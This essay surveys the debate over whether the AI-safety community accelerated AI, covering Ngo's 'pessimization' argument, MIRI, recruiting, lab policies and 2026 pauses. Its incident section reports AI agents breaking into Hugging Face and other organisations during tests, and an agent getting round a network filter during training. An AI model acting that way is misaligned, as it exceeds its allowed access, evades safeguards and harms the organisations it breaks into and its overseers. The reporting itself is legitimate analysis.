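In 2026 Ngo began publishing a series of posts on LessWrong centred on this way of thinking, which he calls "jumping down the slippery slope". People see an outcome as so inevitable that their own contribution hardly matters, and so they end up pushing the world towards it faster. Altman's email is his main example. One reader objected that Altman had made no mistake, because he was looking for a way to gain power and found one. If so, the people who accepted his reasons were the ones who made the mistake.

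Ngo thinks this reasoning goes wrong because it treats each person's effect as marginal. Very few people took superhuman AI seriously in the 2010s, so each of them had an unusually large effect. His example is Open Philanthropy's grant, which made up a much larger share of OpenAI's donations than people assumed at the time. Ngo also rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same. If two groups cause a harm that either could have caused alone, he holds both responsible.

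His other term is "pessimization", which means tending to achieve the opposite of one's stated goal. Alignment researchers had said they would advance alignment faster than capabilities. Ngo thinks they mostly did the reverse, and that some gained a great deal of power by doing so. His main concern is trust. He argues in *What just happened?* that people who habitually achieve the opposite of what they intend should not have great power, and neither should a community that fails to hold them to account.

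Ngo traces the trouble partly to a taste for prestige. Holden Karnofsky first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007 and set them aside, largely because no impressive experts had endorsed them. He changed his mind after *Superintelligence* impressed prominent people, and Open Philanthropy made its first AI-safety grant in 2015. Ngo expected the funder to conclude that MIRI had been right early and to support it generously. Its first grant to MIRI, in 2016, was $500,000. In 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million, university groups almost $10 million and OpenAI $30 million. One of its staff explained that MIRI's research had won little support among AI researchers. Ngo objects that most of those researchers did not yet believe in the danger, so Open Philanthropy was relying on people it thought were wrong.

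### MIRI's own plan to build AI

Wei Dai, the cryptographer who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, thought this account was too favorable to MIRI. Ngo had called the early rationalists "a beacon of intellectual clarity". Dai replied that MIRI had intended for years to build a self-improving friendly AI with a small team that might include a single philosopher. He argued that more money from Open Philanthropy in 2016 would have funded an attempt to do this.

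Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had such a plan in 2016. Dai pointed out that MIRI had stated the plan around 2013 and that he could find no clear retraction until much later. He also said that Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, had told him it was recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. By then MIRI's aim had become more modest. It wanted an AI that could carry out one decisive task, such as preventing anyone else from building a dangerous AI, instead of one that would look after humanity's interests in general.

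Ngo seems to have accepted the claim, though the evidence for it is one former employee's account and an absence of retractions. In his next post he wrote that, as he understood it, MIRI had been trying to build AGI itself. He still defends MIRI because its plan "failed gracefully". MIRI planned to begin with agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what an intelligent agent is, and when that proved too hard it built nothing. OpenAI's researchers, by contrast, spent money and computing power on systems that worked even though the researchers did not understand them.

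This is a good reason to think MIRI did less harm than OpenAI. It is much weaker evidence of better judgement, because MIRI might have pressed on if its theory had succeeded. Dai concludes that people in general, including rationalists, are bad at strategy, and that corrupt incentives don't fully explain why. His scepticism has a good record, since he criticised MIRI's plan when most of LessWrong supported it.

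### Was there a better strategy?

Another reader doubted that anyone had made a mistake, arguing that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while AI was weak, and that any warning about AGI was bound to inspire some people to build it. On this view, almost any strategy would have advanced capabilities more than alignment, and Ngo has to show that a better one was available.

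Ngo replied that he could not prove the work had done more harm than good and was not trying to settle that question. He wanted people to notice how far the results were from the plan, and how readily those involved had found reasons not to notice. A critic said that in that case "pessimization" was the wrong word. Some effective altruists would have helped farm animals if they had never worked on AI, he argued, but nobody would say the movement had pessimized animal welfare. He thought the charge fitted the community as a whole only if alignment would be in a better state had the community never existed, which he doubted. He found it more plausible of Anthropic's founders, who may have drawn people away from safety research.

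*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo's opening post, considers what the community could have done instead and suggests that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could have agreed to stop at the same point, measured by tests that an independent body ran for all three. Their actual commitments did not fit together. OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with and help a careful rival that came close to AGI first, typically one with a better-than-even chance of getting there within two years. Google DeepMind's framework allowed the company to count a release as low-risk if other firms already had similar models with few safeguards, so one careless competitor could make further releases acceptable.

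Even a shared promise would have needed people inside the labs to enforce it. The post reviews OpenAI's internal struggles, including the departures of Musk and the Amodeis, the failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023 and the end of its main alignment team, and credits the safety side with very few wins. It argues that if winning such a fight takes half of a lab's staff and only one in twenty cares enough, people lack the power to win, rather than underestimating the power they have. Meta and xAI would also have stayed outside any agreement. The post partly agrees with Ngo's worry about trusting Anthropic too much, but finds no other plan.

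Some readers thought the search for a clever strategy was the problem. One proposed asking a five-year-old, who would say to tell the truth, not to make dangerous AI more powerful, and not to start companies that do. Another objected that people can bend rules as easily as predictions, since two honest people may disagree about whether honesty only forbids lying or also requires correcting false impressions. A third replied that a rule is harder to bend once a community has adopted it, whereas someone who judges only by consequences can join a lab next year and cite new evidence.

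The rule against making AI more powerful would have been especially hard for this community to follow. One commenter on *What just happened?* observed that many of its members liked AI and kept their old hopes for it after they saw the danger. The commenter contrasted them with AI ethics researchers, who focus on present harms such as bias, mostly dislike the technology, and have not accidentally advanced it. This explains, without assuming that anyone lied about their reasons, why safety research so often turned into building better models.

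### The reply from Anthropic

Marks, who works at Anthropic and so is an obvious target of Ngo's criticism, replied at length. He said one simple argument could change his career. He was following much the same policy as Christiano and Jan Leike, so if their work had made things worse, he should stop. He agreed that he would have made most of Christiano's choices, and promised not to argue that this time would be different. But he did not accept that their work had made things worse.

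Marks also distrusted Ngo's remedy, which is for alignment researchers to look for deep scientific understanding, as Darwin did when he studied birds and beetles that other people found ordinary. Marks thinks practical uses are the best test of whether an insight is real, and that researchers who don't use that test are likely to follow fashions. Ngo replied that researchers who only ask whether a method works learn very little from the answer.

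Marks and Ngo came closest to each other's position when they discussed a comparison with the First World War. Marks likened some safety researchers to engineers who make weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that this also helps their army fight. Ngo asked him to imagine people in 1905 who foresee the war and warn about modern weapons so vividly that several powers open new weapons departments. The group's leaders take jobs there, and their precise weapons attract enormous investment. In Ngo's scenario, everyone who cares about peace is soon working on targeting, and nobody can tell who wants to prevent the war, who is making excuses and who is lying.

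Marks proposed testing his own motives by asking whether he would be glad for every AI company to read his research. If so, he reasoned, he was not doing it to put Anthropic ahead. He conceded that he had been publishing less, partly because some of the work made models more valuable and publishing it would have meant arguing with colleagues who wanted to win the commercial race. Ngo took this as a sign of the problem he was describing.

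Marks also thought it very unlikely that anyone trying to improve the world would do best by speeding up their favourite AI company. He said safety teams were a better choice, as were outside groups such as METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and the British government's AI Security Institute. Although he did not announce any plan to leave Anthropic, he doubted that staying at a lab to influence it from within would work for much longer, because he expected employees to matter less as AI does more of the research.

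### Credit for staying out

Ngo asks people to be ready to give up money, prestige or power, and to say in public what would change their minds. He points out that if Dario Amodei had openly stated the plan not to push the frontier, Anthropic's staff and supporters could have objected when he dropped it. Jan Kulveit, whose research group in Prague had kept its ideas for improving language models to itself, explained that few people will do as Ngo asks because nobody gets credit for steps they did not take.

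His example was Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo admires for leaving OpenAI and warning the public about it. Kulveit said that a wiser Kokotajlo would never have joined the company, and that hardly anyone would then have heard of him. Ngo also owes a good deal of his audience and savings to DeepMind and OpenAI, and he agreed that this should make readers more sceptical of him. He thought a community that did reward people for staying out would achieve more in the long run, even if it stayed small. But he conceded that Hoffman had been roughly the critic the community needed, years before anyone else, and that the wider community had hardly noticed him.

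Different parts of the community give credit to different people. Habryka said he would much rather invite Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician known for his work on agent foundations, to a private event than a former lab employee. Another reader answered that beyond the circle around Lightcone and MIRI, lab employees look like the experts and have the money. A third expected money to decide who gets credit. If Anthropic gave away $5 billion the next year, he wrote, it would go to the people who had stayed on good terms with the company, and they would be offering jobs to the next graduates.

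## Whether the same influence also made AI safer

Richard Ngo declines to say whether speeding up AI harmed the world, because he doesn't trust himself to judge that reliably. Anyone who tries has to use the same standard when assigning the community responsibility for harms and for benefits. If the rationalists and effective altruists are to blame for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, they also deserve credit for the field of AI safety, which grew out of the same writings, donors and friendships. If other people would soon have built similar labs, other people might also have started safety research.

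### The argument over recruiting

Both sides applied this rule in March 2026 when discussing Bergal (2026), *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Asya Bergal works on the team at Coefficient Giving that funds recruitment and training for people to work on AI risk, which it calls capacity-building. The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

Her main evidence is a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked for the four biggest influences on their careers, 60 per cent named a programme or organisation that her team funded. A quarter named a university group, a fifth named 80,000 Hours and 11 per cent named Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. Bergal warns that her team found some of the respondents through the same organisations, and that people answering a funder's survey may think first of what it funds. But even if the true figure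 were 30 per cent rather than 60, the community would still have had a large influence on the safety field.

The labs benefited from the same recruiting. Marius Hobbhahn, who was handed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university, later founded Apollo Research, an independent group that tests AI models. Neel Nanda, who found LessWrong through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction and had expected to go into finance, took a job at Anthropic and then moved to Google DeepMind. Ben Landau-Taylor says these programmes supplied all the leading labs with much of their best research talent.

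One commenter on Bergal's post shared this worry. Another replied with a hypothetical example. If 10,000 people work on making AI more capable and 1,000 on making it safe, and a training programme adds 500 to each group, the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers falls from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1, so safety benefits even though half the graduates work on capabilities.

The ratio matters because it determines how much safety work people finish in time. If reaching AGI takes a fixed amount of capabilities research, the safety research done by then is proportional to

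safety researchers ÷ capabilities researchers

In the example this rises from 0.10 to about 0.14. AGI arrives roughly 5 per cent sooner, but researchers have done 43 per cent more safety work by then. On these assumptions a programme breaks even if it produces one safety researcher for every ten people who go into capabilities. MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, far exceeds that ratio. An early analysis found 78 per cent of its graduates doing alignment research, either in a job or independently, and 1.4 per cent working on capabilities. Someone at MATS later gave a lower ratio of eight graduates in safety jobs for each one in capabilities.

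This calculation assumes that people with safety jobs do not make AI more capable, and the history of RLHF is a good reason to doubt that. It also counts everyone equally, although a few founders can matter more than thousands of employees. One participant argued that capacity-building has probably done strong net harm so far if DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic count among its results.

Oliver Habryka, who had blamed the community for its part in founding the labs, found this plausible but not obvious. He replied that anyone who counts the harms that broadly must also count the benefits broadly. He said the community has a long public record of worrying about AI for unselfish reasons and is one of the few places people turn to when they want to know what to do. He thought this might outweigh the harm from speeding up AI. A defender of capacity-building agreed and added that without the movement,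 people would face the same dangers "more blindly", with little extra time.

The formula can also show how large the safety field would need to be to make up for lost time. Suppose AGI would have arrived 20 years after serious safety research began, and the community brought it forward by *d* years. The total amount of safety work is unchanged if the community made the field larger by a factor of

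20 ÷ (20 − *d*)

The break-even figure is 1.11 for a speed-up of two years and 1.33 for five years. The community very probably exceeded it, because in 2015 hardly anyone else would pay for research on the danger of extinction from AI. After ChatGPT's release, the safety field, like the labs, became easier to replace.

But if most safety research achieves little, more of it doesn't make up for the years lost to faster AI development, which would also have given governments and voters time to prepare. Habryka thinks most current alignment research is useless and sees the benefit mainly in helping people understand what is happening. He therefore thinks capacity-building programmes are likely to do harm if they send people where they are rewarded for building stronger AI or becoming powerful themselves, and likely to do good if they put people in a position to inform others.

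### Better founders than the alternatives

The labs' defenders also argue that someone was going to build AGI, and that it is better if the builders have thought about the danger. Jacob Hilton made a partial case of this kind in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, which he wrote in 2022 while working there. He wrote that OpenAI's leaders knew the argument that AI could destroy humanity and agreed with its basic outline. He estimated that about 100 of OpenAI's researchers worked on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. A lab whose founders had never worried about extinction would probably have hired far fewer than 30 alignment researchers.

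Hilton did not claim that OpenAI's influence was good overall. He thought GPT-3 had started something of a competition in language models, and that the company should put more of its effort into alignment. He guessed that if he had to either speed up or slow down its capabilities work, he would slow it down.

His readers mostly attacked the assumption that having alignment researchers makes a lab safer. One compared OpenAI to a school that plans to have its pupils jump off a skyscraper and reassures a worried pupil that everyone will wear a hard hat. If methods such as RLHF will not work on a machine much more capable than people, the number of researchers developing them matters little. Another reader wrote a parody in which the tobacco company Philip Morris corrects misconceptions about itself.

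A former OpenAI researcher gave a more balanced assessment in the same discussion. He thought OpenAI had meaningfully hastened AI and had not taken this harm seriously enough. He also thought the overhang argument had turned out to be partly right, because spending money on AI early had slowed later progress. He valued that slowdown more than the extra safety research a delay would have allowed. But a delay would also have given the safety community time to grow, and he thought losses like this outweighed the benefit, so he judged the overall effect to be negative.

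An admirer of Yudkowsky on LessWrong credited him with the labs that now lead the field, writing that without him AGI would have come from a finance company or a purely commercial firm like Google, Microsoft or Facebook. This is hard to reconcile with the facts that Google has owned DeepMind since 2014 and that DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. The community added labs whose founders worried about AI's dangers, but it didn't keep finance and commercial firms out of the field.

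More labs also make a race harder to stop. A critic of Anthropic pointed out that if two companies have to drop out before a race can end, the world would be safer with only one of them. This argument was stronger when there were only two or three leading labs. In July 2026, Scott Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that removing any one company would slow AI by less than 10 per cent, because its staff and its suppliers' computers would go to competitors. His estimate is for closing a lab today, so it is only weak evidence of what would have happened if nobody had founded OpenAI in 2015.

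### Earlier AI as a benefit

Tyler Cowen doesn't see AI's earlier arrival as a drawback, because, as he argued on Marginal Revolution, people take no real interest in AI safety until AI makes progress. Some of the community's experience supports him. A LessWrong member who had been pessimistic about government action until about 2021 later admitted being wrong, because events had alarmed far more people than the member expected. Another thought OpenAI had reduced the danger overall by releasing useful, visibly flawed products, which gave the public something concrete to argue about.

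A reader replied that OpenAI's work could have had a good effect without improving on what would otherwise have happened. Suppose that without OpenAI, Google had released a similar chatbot two years later, delaying public concern by two years. If dangerous AI had also come two years later, people would have had just as long to act. Releasing ChatGPT early helped only if it brought public concern forward by more than it brought AGI forward. That is quite possible, since a chatbot can alarm millions of people without containing any new discovery, but Cowen does not show that it happened.

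Cowen also expected the warnings to backfire politically. He compared AI risk to the issues that American voters associate with one party. Once people see AI as a threat to human survival, he argued, national security officials will take charge of the issue, and they are unlikely to handle it as the people who raised the alarm would like. He suggested that those people would do better to focus on copyright and libel. His argument is a reason to doubt that such warnings will slow AI down, whether or not the labs were a mistake.

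### Failing on their own terms

Landau-Taylor, writing in Palladium, makes a prediction like Cowen's but is much harsher about the people involved. He expects that if they persuade the American government that AI will decide the future, the government will develop it for the military, as he says it has done with every important new technology for a century. He says he warned of a similar effect in 2013, when he asked two leading rationalists, one of them then the head of MIRI, why they expected raising awareness of AGI to help when it might inspire people to build it. By his account, both had already considered this and found it entirely plausible, but neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the risk. This is his recollection of a private conversation, though it fits Shane Legg's public exchange with Yudkowsky five years earlier.

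Landau-Taylor does not think the speed-up made AI more dangerous. He sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon, and he thinks American institutions are getting worse, so a delay of five or ten years could leave a less competent government in charge when superintelligence arrives. If he is right, the community's failure to achieve its aim may have caused no harm. Most members can't accept that defence, because they want more time and expect people to use it well.

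Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of both movements, reached a similar conclusion in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. Torres argued that no group had done more to accelerate the race, and that without the "doomers" there would probably be no race. The first claim is defensible if it is about the founding of labs, but in the second Torres overlooks the companies that were bidding for Hinton's team in 2012 and what Google had built by 2020.

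Torres concluded that governments should stop listening to these people, and compared them to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then asks to be made captain. Their record is a good reason to be careful about giving them power, which is also Ngo's view in *What just happened?*, but it does not make their warnings false.

### Policies and incidents

One way to test whether founders who worry about AI risk run safer labs is to compare their labs with others. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Meta and xAI published theirs in February 2025, after promising to do so at a summit in Seoul. The three labs with the closest ties to the community went first, and the other two followed an existing practice. But these policies are only promises, and Anthropic weakened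 its own in 2026.

The Future of Life Institute graded seven companies on safety in July 2025. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Meta and xAI each got a D, and two Chinese companies, Zhipu and DeepSeek, failed. This is the order one would expect if the community's influence made labs more careful. However, Jaan Tallinn co-founded the institute, and it graded companies on the things his network cares about.

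None of this prevented the incidents of 2026. In July, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Alexander cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took almost a week to catch them. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

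Sam Altman said the Hugging Face attack was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". Alexander found this hard to understand, because Altman had read predictions of exactly this sort of event in the literature on AI risk. Altman's early worry had not made OpenAI ready. These incidents do not show whether other labs are safer, though. OpenAI and Anthropic had some of the most capable agents and were deliberately testing them for dangerous abilities, and a company that tests less will find and disclose less.

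### Pauses and calls to slow down

OpenAI stopped some of its training after the Hugging Face attack. In August it said it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported. In September, after an agent got round a network filter during training, OpenAI also halted other work in which its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India. Alexander took the first pause as evidence that the attack was not a publicity stunt, because a company would be unlikely to invent an incident that stopped its own training. He said he would admit he was wrong if it turned out OpenAI had needed to rearrange its computers anyway.

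More than 1,000 employees of leading labs signed an open letter that summer, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Five of Anthropic's seven founders signed, and so did one of DeepMind's three. Dario Amodei's name appeared after the letter came out, and OpenAI endorsed it without Altman's signature. Alexander saw no sign of support from Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg's absence fits the idea that founders with ties to the community are more willing to slow down. But Musk and Hassabis, who took the danger seriously before 2015, also seem not to have backed the letter, and Meta's chief scientist signed it.

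In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for the industry to coordinate its pace and for outside evaluators to work inside the labs. Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let the evaluators in. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, took a less flattering view, suggesting that spending billions on a race to build ever larger models may not be the best way to sell AI. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, had already compared August's lull to a motor race under a caution flag, but noted that the labs had no formal agreement to slow down.

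The AI companies did not slow down much in autumn 2026. In early November, ABC News reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as the year before (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). According to *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Amodei said in 2022 that Anthropic should build models close to the best available without racing ahead. OpenAI and Google also released new models in November 2026, according to the rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196*.

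Anthropic then made a larger sacrifice by putting off pre-training its next model until at least January, a delay reported on 30 November in Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. Dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were joining them. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if the safeguards were not good enough by January.

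Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, so it could easily afford a six-week delay. But a newly listed company has reason to avoid telling shareholders that its next product will be late. This is the best evidence so far that worried founders will sometimes give something up. Six weeks is still far less than even the lowest serious estimates of how much the community as a whole sped up AI, which run to months. It is also impossible to know whether a company with ordinary founders would have done the same under the pressure of that year, because Google and Meta had not had to disclose similar incidents.

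Amodei doesn't want to rely on the founders' good intentions. He wrote that only a law could make every company comply, and proposed risk assessments before each training run, mandatory outside testing and a regulator that could block a dangerous release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists among his other principles a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people. Such rules would also apply to companies whose founders never read Bostrom or Yudkowsky.
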